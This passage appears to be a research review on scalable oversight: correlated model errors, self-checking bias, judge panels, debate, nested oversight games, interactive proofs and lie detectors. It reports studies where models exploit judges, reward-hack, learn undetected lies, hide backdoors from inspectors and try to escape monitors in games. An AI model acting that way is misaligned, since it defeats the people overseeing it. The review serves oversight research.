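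A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same trend. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models still shared more errors after the researchers controlled for company.

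A selection effect could explain some of the trend, because as models become more accurate, more of their remaining errors may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two good models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much of the correlation needs a special explanation. It reanalyses the two leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues, using a method from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Difficulty matters because two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will look correlated even if nothing else links them. Allowing for it shrank the unexplained correlation considerably and made some of it slightly negative.

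This method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a misconception that every model shares looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this weakness. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. On the leaderboard with more varied models, some similarity remained that followed developers and model families instead of subject matter. Their main experiments also measured how correlated the models were, not whether correlation rises with ability, so they weaken the case for that trend without refuting it.

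When both models make the same error, the supervisor misses it whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models fail together because they had similar training, a checker with different training should help. If they do so because the question is hard, the checker needs more ability or more evidence.

### Judges that favor similar models

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

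Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The bias therefore extends beyond models favoring their own writing, and choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove it.

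Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without any favoritism. They used one model as the judge and marked the other models against its answers. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

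### Accepting one's own wrong answers

A model that checks its own work is the extreme case of similarity. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models that can read images. The models answered questions from five medical datasets, such as what a scan shows, and then judged whether proposed answers were correct. When checking their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

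The researchers then gave each model wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without revealing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors. The odds were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

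The models did not need to recognise their own work for this to happen. A model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, whereas other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer. Jin and colleagues found that hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it.

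Many of the verdicts also depended little on the image. When the researchers replaced an image with a similar one from the same dataset, models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted with the original image, and 70.4% of the correct ones.

A self-check that approves errors can make later answers worse. In another test, each model revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and approved by the checker.

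These were small models working on images, and frontier models may behave differently. When Pandit and colleagues tested three frontier models on proofs, not every model was worst at catching its own errors. But the problem does extend beyond images. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions when checking their own work or that of others in their family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family.

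Models sometimes fail to correct an error simply because it is in their own output. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench*, cited in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, tested 14 open models. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, even though they caught the same errors when they came from outside. Checking in a fresh conversation might fix this kind of failure, but it can't fix the kind that Jin and colleagues found, because their checkers already had a fresh conversation.

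### A checker from another family

One remedy is to use a checker from a different model family, which in some tests works as well as using a stronger checker. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an answer and measured the probability it assigned to the answer's words. A low probability suggested an error. The second model didn't have to write anything, so the check took little compute.

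On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, this separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty (0.5 is guessing). The results had almost no correlation (0.12) with how much more accurate the second model was. Some of the best results came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families. The researchers suggest that such models make different confident mistakes, so one can expose the other's.

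On TriviaQA, where models write answers to trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUC was 0.63, and the AUC averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A second model of the same size may not know the fact either. School-level mathematics problems showed no clear trend.

The MMLU result doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, because the checker was always at least as accurate as the generator. In the most successful pairing, the checker, Qwen2.5 7B, correctly answered 72% of the questions and the generator, OLMo 7B, 56%, although the two models are about the same size. The result also comes from only about 15 pairs, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

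The method also seems to work mainly by finding questions that the second model would have answered differently. When asked outright whether an answer was true, the second model was close to guessing on MMLU. Simply comparing the two models' answers gave an AUC of 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on the mathematics problems. A signal based on disagreement cannot detect mistakes that both models make. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, where the two were almost equally accurate, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

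Gorbett and colleagues later measured these shared mistakes directly in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They recorded the models' own yes-or-no verdicts and trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

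The formula explains why the benefit was so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models will then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while instead reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A slightly less accurate checker from another family could easily be worse overall.

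Model family also poorly predicted how a particular pair would do, since the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Developers would learn more by measuring how often a pair makes the same errors on a sample with known answers. Family may matter more when one model checks another's written work, as in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, because the errors then come from the generator. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims and acknowledge that errors could be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

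### Adding more checkers

If one checker from another family helps a little, a panel of many might seem to help a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

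effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made it equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation.

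Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But panels also do badly on questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

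A majority vote discards an objection that only one model raises. Flagging anything that any model objects to, as in the pooled reviews of psychology papers, would keep that objection but also every model's false alarms.

Correlations between pairs of models don't reveal how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models each answer the same four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong, first case | Models that are wrong, second case |
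|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares exactly one error, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But all three models fail together on one question in the first case and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8% on the full set. Unlike such a method, a checker can reject every answer, but to do so it would have to recognise errors on a problem that none of the 67 models had solved.

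Chen's results are compatible with variety being useful. When models were equally good, groups whose models failed on different questions did better than groups whose models made similar mistakes. The gains came from this difference rather than from the number of models.

### Repeating the same check

Developers often run a check several times and keep only the outputs that pass every time. If each check were independent, a few would be enough to remove almost all errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, an analysis by Jiangang Han, works out what happens when some errors are much more likely to pass than others. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, and checks never reject correct work, then after k checks:

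reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

Here reliability is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and mₖ is the share of wrong outputs that pass all k checks.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct and always pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 30 contain a mistake that the checker shares, so they always pass too. The other 270 each have a 10% chance of passing any one check. On average, a wrong output has a 19% chance of passing a check. The table compares this checker with one that gives every wrong output the same 19% chance of passing, independently on each check.

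| Number of checks | Wrong outputs left, shared mistakes | Reliability | Wrong outputs left, independent checks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 92.5% | 57 | 92.5% |
| 2 | 32.7 | 95.5% | 10.8 | 98.5% |
| 3 | 30.3 | 95.9% | 2.1 | 99.7% |
| No limit | 30 | 95.9% | 0 | 100% |

The two checkers look identical after one check. The first check removes most of the errors the checker can catch, so most of the errors left for the second are ones the checker can't catch. After the third check, reliability is close to its ceiling of 700/730. A developer who measured the first check and assumed independence would expect about two wrong outputs to survive three checks, but about 30 would.

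Extra checks can also reduce reliability if the checker sometimes rejects correct work. In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are correct, and a check passes 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones on average. Reliability rises to 78.7% after five checks but drops to 62.3% after 20. Few of the correct outputs are certain to pass, so repeated checks gradually remove them, while some wrong outputs pass nearly every time.

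Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it doesn't show how large the core of undetectable errors is for any real checker. This core may grow as generators improve, since checkers detect a smaller share of the errors that stronger generators make. To estimate the correlation between checks, a developer needs a sample of the generator's own wrong outputs and at least two verdicts on each. Estimating the ceiling on reliability takes far more data. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per output could barely distinguish errors that always pass, which limit reliability to 91%, from errors that pass 97% of the time, which set no limit.

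### Tests and outside evidence

A checker can sometimes find a shared mistake by doing something other than solving the problem again. Jin and colleagues built MirageCheck, in which the model produces a rival to the original answer and identifies a visible difference between them. If the answers differ on whether an abnormality is in the left or right lung, for example, the question becomes which side it is on. The model then looks at the image in a fresh conversation, without seeing either answer, and its observation determines whether the original answer is kept.

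MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with about 73% for an ordinary check in the same comparison. But the published averages imply that it also accepted only about 62% of correct answers, down from 84%. A rough d-prime calculation suggests that an ordinary checker strict enough to reject that many correct answers would accept only about 47% of wrong ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rejecting answers more readily, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones better. The method also needs the model to produce an answer that differs from the original, which it often can't do when it repeats its own mistake.

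Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test misses errors where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. If models were trained to be consistent, more of their shared errors would be of this kind.

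Tools and documents can supply information that neither model has. A program can check arithmetic, Lean can check a formal proof, and reading a cited paper can reveal that an author has misdescribed it. These checks don't depend on whether the two models had similar training, but a model usually still decides which ones to run. If the model that writes a test has misread the task, a program with the same misreading will pass. The program that left out tied mountain heights, for instance, would pass any test without tied heights.

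People also make different mistakes from models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli's panel of models was worth 2.18 votes, while the comparable figure for human annotators was 5.79. This advantage depends on people forming their own judgment before they see a model's answer, since reading it first can lead to the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues described.

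## What oversight plans need from their checkers

Plans for scalable oversight usually supplement a single checker with a critic, an opponent, a chain of intermediate models or a way to check samples. Each addition changes which skills the checker needs. Some plans need only a relative advantage for truth, meaning that a judge who hears both sides picks the true one more often than the false one. Others need a checker that catches nearly every error that matters, and that checker has to keep improving as the work gets harder.

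These plans are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods in production.

### Critiques and recursive reward modelling

In the simplest plan, one model does the work, another writes a critique, and a person uses the critique to accept or reject the work. During training, the person's verdicts determine the reward. The critic therefore has to find nearly every serious flaw and explain it well enough for the person to judge.

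In recursive reward modelling, when a task becomes too hard for people to evaluate directly, developers split the evaluation into easier parts and train an assistant for each. To evaluate a research report, for example, one assistant might check the statistics, another the citations, and another whether the abstract matches the results. With these assistants' help, people can train a more capable system, which can then help evaluate a harder task, and the process can repeat over several levels.

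The premise is that Leike's argument applies at every level, so evaluating a task with help must always be easier than doing it. But the assistants also have to be accurate in absolute terms, because whenever they miss an error, training rewards the model for making it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

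Splitting up the evaluation may also make omissions harder to catch. If a study has no control group, the statistics, citations and abstract can each look fine. Someone has to notice that none of the assistants was checking for a control group. Models may do this poorly, since all seven of the errors that every system missed in Litvak's psychology papers were omissions.

Some judgments may not split into easy parts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Expert physicists might be in the same position with superhuman research. Carlsmith's nearer goal is AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, and work at that level should be substantially easier to evaluate.

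### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Training rewards the winner, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, so the judge might need to check only one step of a thousand-step argument.

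In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this result. The models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them must argue for the truth. The last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater a relative advantage.

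A relative advantage is more useful in training than in a single decision. Suppose a judge picks the true side in 60% of debates. Over thousands of debates, arguing for the truth earns more reward, so training reinforces it. But a developer who used the same judge to decide whether to release a system would have a 40% chance of making the wrong decision. The advantage also has to hold for every important kind of question. If the judge is right about 80% of routine questions and 40% of subtle ones, the average may look acceptable while training rewards lying about the subtle ones.

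An honest debater can also lose its advantage when nobody can find the false step in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a debater who claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim would require factoring the number, which may be impractical. If the opponent picks a claim at random, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

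Prover-estimator debate tries to fix this by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The opponent could give every claim a probability slightly below 100%, which is consistent with one of them being false. If the dishonest debater can't tell which claim is false either, it can't exploit the errors in these estimates. The guarantee also requires a form of stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer.

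Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short arguments from each side. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges read a single model's arguments for one of the answers, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

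The rise is unlikely to be chance, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group had only about 92 judges, judging by the percentages, so their final score isn't reliably better than that. They also started ten points below the comparison group, which gave them more room to improve.

AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. When panels of similar judges discussed the answer, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

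Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged the solution. They compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

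| Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had not simply become more willing to reject any solution. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised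 its disagreement rather than testing it.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs where debate helped were also the most capable. Still, the results suggest that a relative advantage for truth isn't enough. The critic must be able to detect errors the judge would miss, and the judge must be able and willing to confirm them. Letting the models rebut each other made no measurable difference, so for a single verdict, one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a debate.

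Debate may matter more in training than these tests show. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In another experiment they cite, training against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters can manipulate a judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can deserve to win and make only true statements, yet choose them to shape how the judge interprets the evidence.

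### Chains of overseers

If a person can't oversee a very capable model directly, a chain of models might bridge the gap. People check a slightly more capable model, and once they trust it, it checks the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a model trying to escape oversight. Each has an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is:

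chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

These scores measure skill at one game, so Engels and colleagues also needed a measure of general ability. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill depends on general ability g in three stages:

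- skill = low plateau, if g is below g₁
- skill = low plateau + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = high plateau, if g is above g₂

A model whose general ability is below g₁ can't play the game at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability raises its skill at the game by α. Above g₂, extra ability no longer helps, just as it wouldn't help a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Models followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where their skill rose until they found the winning strategy and then levelled off.

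The researchers then had up to 14 models play four games that imitate oversight. In Debate, a judge chose between two debaters. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a player who was secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hid malicious behavior in a program and another inspected it. In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrated the outcome. For each game, they fitted lines to the scores and calculated the chance that a chain with the best number of steps would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

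| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers improved much faster than inspectors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improved, escaping AIs stayed roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The estimates also assume that performance never plateaus, and they extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, less than the 400-point gap in the table.

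Backdoor Code comes closest to the checking skills in earlier sections, and its inspectors barely improved with general ability. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector than those of weaker models. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary mistakes were harder to catch when a stronger model had made them.

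A flat stretch in the overseers' skill can ruin a chain. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. The goal is to oversee a model 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step:

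| Number of steps | Overseers keep improving | Overseers have stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.8% |

When overseers improve, smaller steps help because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level. When they don't, every new overseer has the same skill as the last while the opponents get stronger, so extra steps only add chances to fail and the best chain has a single step. If instead the most capable opponents have stopped improving, the overseers can catch up. If the first overseer is too weak to play the game at all, adding slightly better overseers doesn't help until one of them is good enough to play.

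A chain therefore demands the most from checkers, because every skill that matters has to keep improving at every step. A model's general rating could rise by hundreds of points while its ability to notice omissions stayed flat, and a calculation based on the general rating would not show this.

The games leave out several other difficulties. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and an AI that describes an escape in a story may not be able to carry it out. An inspector in Backdoor Code only had to flag programs that contained a backdoor, so flagging every program would have won every time. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently, but models in a chain could share the same blind spots. The next step also requires the model being checked to become a trustworthy overseer, and catching its misbehavior in a game doesn't make it one.

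Even a low failure rate adds up if developers repeat the process with every new generation. If each generation has a chance p of escaping control for good, and a new one arrives every τ years, then:

time until the chance of keeping control falls to 50% = τ × log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

With a 10% risk and a new generation every six months, this takes about 3.3 years.

### Proofs that need no honest opponent

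Two papers from 2026 try to keep debate's efficiency without assuming that one of the models is honest. Both use interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks unpredictable questions, and a prover defending a false claim is very unlikely to pass.

Classical interactive proofs need a complete mathematical description of the computation they check. Nobody has such a description of human judgment, so Chen and colleagues treat it as an oracle, which the verifier can query but can't look inside. No method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle, because if the answer depends on every one of the oracle's responses, the verifier has to check them all.

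Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their main methods to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's responses change. In simplified form, the prover lists the responses that it says the oracle gave and proves that they lead to the claimed output. If that output is wrong, more than a share ε of the listed responses must be false. The verifier asks the oracle about k of them, chosen at random:

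chance of missing every false response < (1 − ε)^k

If ε is 5%, 90 checks reduce this chance to about 1%, whether the list has a thousand responses or a billion. Another method doesn't require robustness but assumes the oracle has a simple algebraic form.

A cheating prover might change its list depending on which responses the verifier asks about. Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums or cryptography, which add work. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead have the verifier, which controls the machine that runs the model, restore the model to a saved state before each question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. This works only if the model has no outside memory that survives the reset.

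Guan and colleagues tested their method with an image classifier as the oracle. The verifier typically needed about 76 queries, even for a computation that would otherwise have used 67 million. On that computation, checking took an eighth as long as running it, not counting a one-time set-up.

The guarantee holds however capable the prover is, so the verifier doesn't have to improve as models do. It also doesn't require true claims to have an advantage in an argument. But the verifier still needs correct answers to the small questions. The proof shows that the output matches what the oracle's judgments imply, so if people consistently misjudge the same kind of passage, their mistake will carry through to the result.

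The robustness requirement may also exclude many of the most important tasks. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage out of 1,000 is wrong, changing a single response would make the contract look sound, so the check isn't robust. A sample of 90 passages would miss the error 91% of the time. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That helps with occasional human slips but not with a single bad passage, because the responses about it would still be a tiny share of the total. A single hidden backdoor in a large program poses the same problem.

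*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for the more common situation in which a person reviews one model's answer. Whether the person accepts the answer depends only on whether it passes a series of checks, however persuasive the model is. Each check must have a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If the checker shares the model's mistake, that chance could be 100%.

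### Training where people can check

Another plan avoids checking the hardest work during training. Developers train a model on tasks that people can evaluate and hope that its good performance carries over to tasks they can't. For example, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design a better test. In a related method, weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and hope it doesn't copy the weaker model's mistakes.

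Training a model on easy tasks in the hope that it will also do well on hard ones requires a reliable checker only for the easy tasks, but developers still have to find out whether the training carried over. They can't measure that directly without a way to evaluate the hard tasks. Carlsmith suggests studying the process that produced the work as well as the work itself, for instance by testing how models' behavior changes between domains or by examining their internal activity. But a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers could distort the behavioral evidence, and perhaps the evidence from its internal activity too.

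Lie detectors are one application of this plan in which scale has helped. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from a model's internal activity, using responses labeled truthful or deceptive. Responses that the classifier flagged went to an expensive reviewer who usually preferred the truth. The rest went to a cheap reviewer who preferred undetected lies to the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers simulated both reviewers and trained the model on their preferences.

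They repeated this with Llama 3 models of five sizes and set each detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of the 1-billion-parameter model's responses were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The trend was robust only when detectors caught at least 80% of lies, and it was noisier in Qwen models. They also did few runs at the largest size.

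The experiment shows that the whole procedure worked better at larger sizes, but better lie detection explains only part of that gain. Since every detector had the same target of 99%, better detectors would mainly produce fewer false alarms. False alarms did tend to fall with size, and AUC, already above 0.98, tended to rise. But larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, which offset their reward models' growing preference for undetected lies.

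The detectors were much less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set them to catch 90% of lies, detectors trained on the same kind of data as the task wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Because the detection rate was held at 90%, the extra false alarms show that these detectors were worse at telling lies from honest responses, rather than just more likely to flag any response. For Qwen, d-prime fell from about 3.4 to between 0.8 and 1.5.

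A similar problem appeared when a detector trained on other models' writing judged a model's own responses. At settings that caught most untruthful responses, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones from one 8-billion-parameter model. Rejecting every flagged response, without using an expensive reviewer, worked about as well as the full method, but mainly because false alarms were rare in the main experiments.

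The setting was also easier than many real ones. Every lie contradicted information in the conversation, so a checker that read the text could have caught it too. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. The trend may be less favorable outside this experiment. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

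### Combining evidence that a model is safe

All these plans could contribute to a larger one, in which AI systems do most of the research on aligning their successors. Before releasing each new model, developers would need an overall estimate of the risk that it is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone and every individual study is sound.

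The studies can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that ten studies each have a 20% chance of finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss the danger, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in 20, even if each study's error rate is still 20%. Someone who checked the studies one at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

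Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AIs do the research than when humans do. AIs may share the same training and data, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare. Training them on human approval also leaves the mistakes reviewers tend to miss. Many fields recover from bad judgments because later experiments expose them, as happened with the aether, which physicists once believed carried light. In alignment, researchers might not discover that an estimate was overconfident until a dangerous model has been released.

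None of the plans above clearly solves this. Recursive debate can narrow a chain of reasoning to one disputed step, but here each step might be sound, and the error would be in how they were combined. The checker would have to notice an assumption that none of the studies states, which is similar to noticing an omission. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing method combines correlated evidence well.

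Carlsmith had already made a more optimistic case in 2025, dividing research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Empirical science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it because they can test predictions and run new experiments. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often never agree.

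Much of alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith expects this part to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. Companies will also want to automate those sciences, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Developers could therefore automate empirical alignment research first and use it to test methods, such as debate and examining a model's internal activity, for checking conceptual alignment research.

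This answers part of the worry, since a study of whether critiques help people find planted errors, for instance, has a clear result that others can repeat. But Carlsmith accepts that judging whether a system is safe is partly conceptual, because it requires combining different kinds of empirical evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest tasks to supervise, while Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researchers will not need major conceptual advances. To help settle the question, researchers could directly test how well models combine evidence by asking them to forecast groups of interdependent events, then checking whether they were overconfident about the combinations as well as the separate events.
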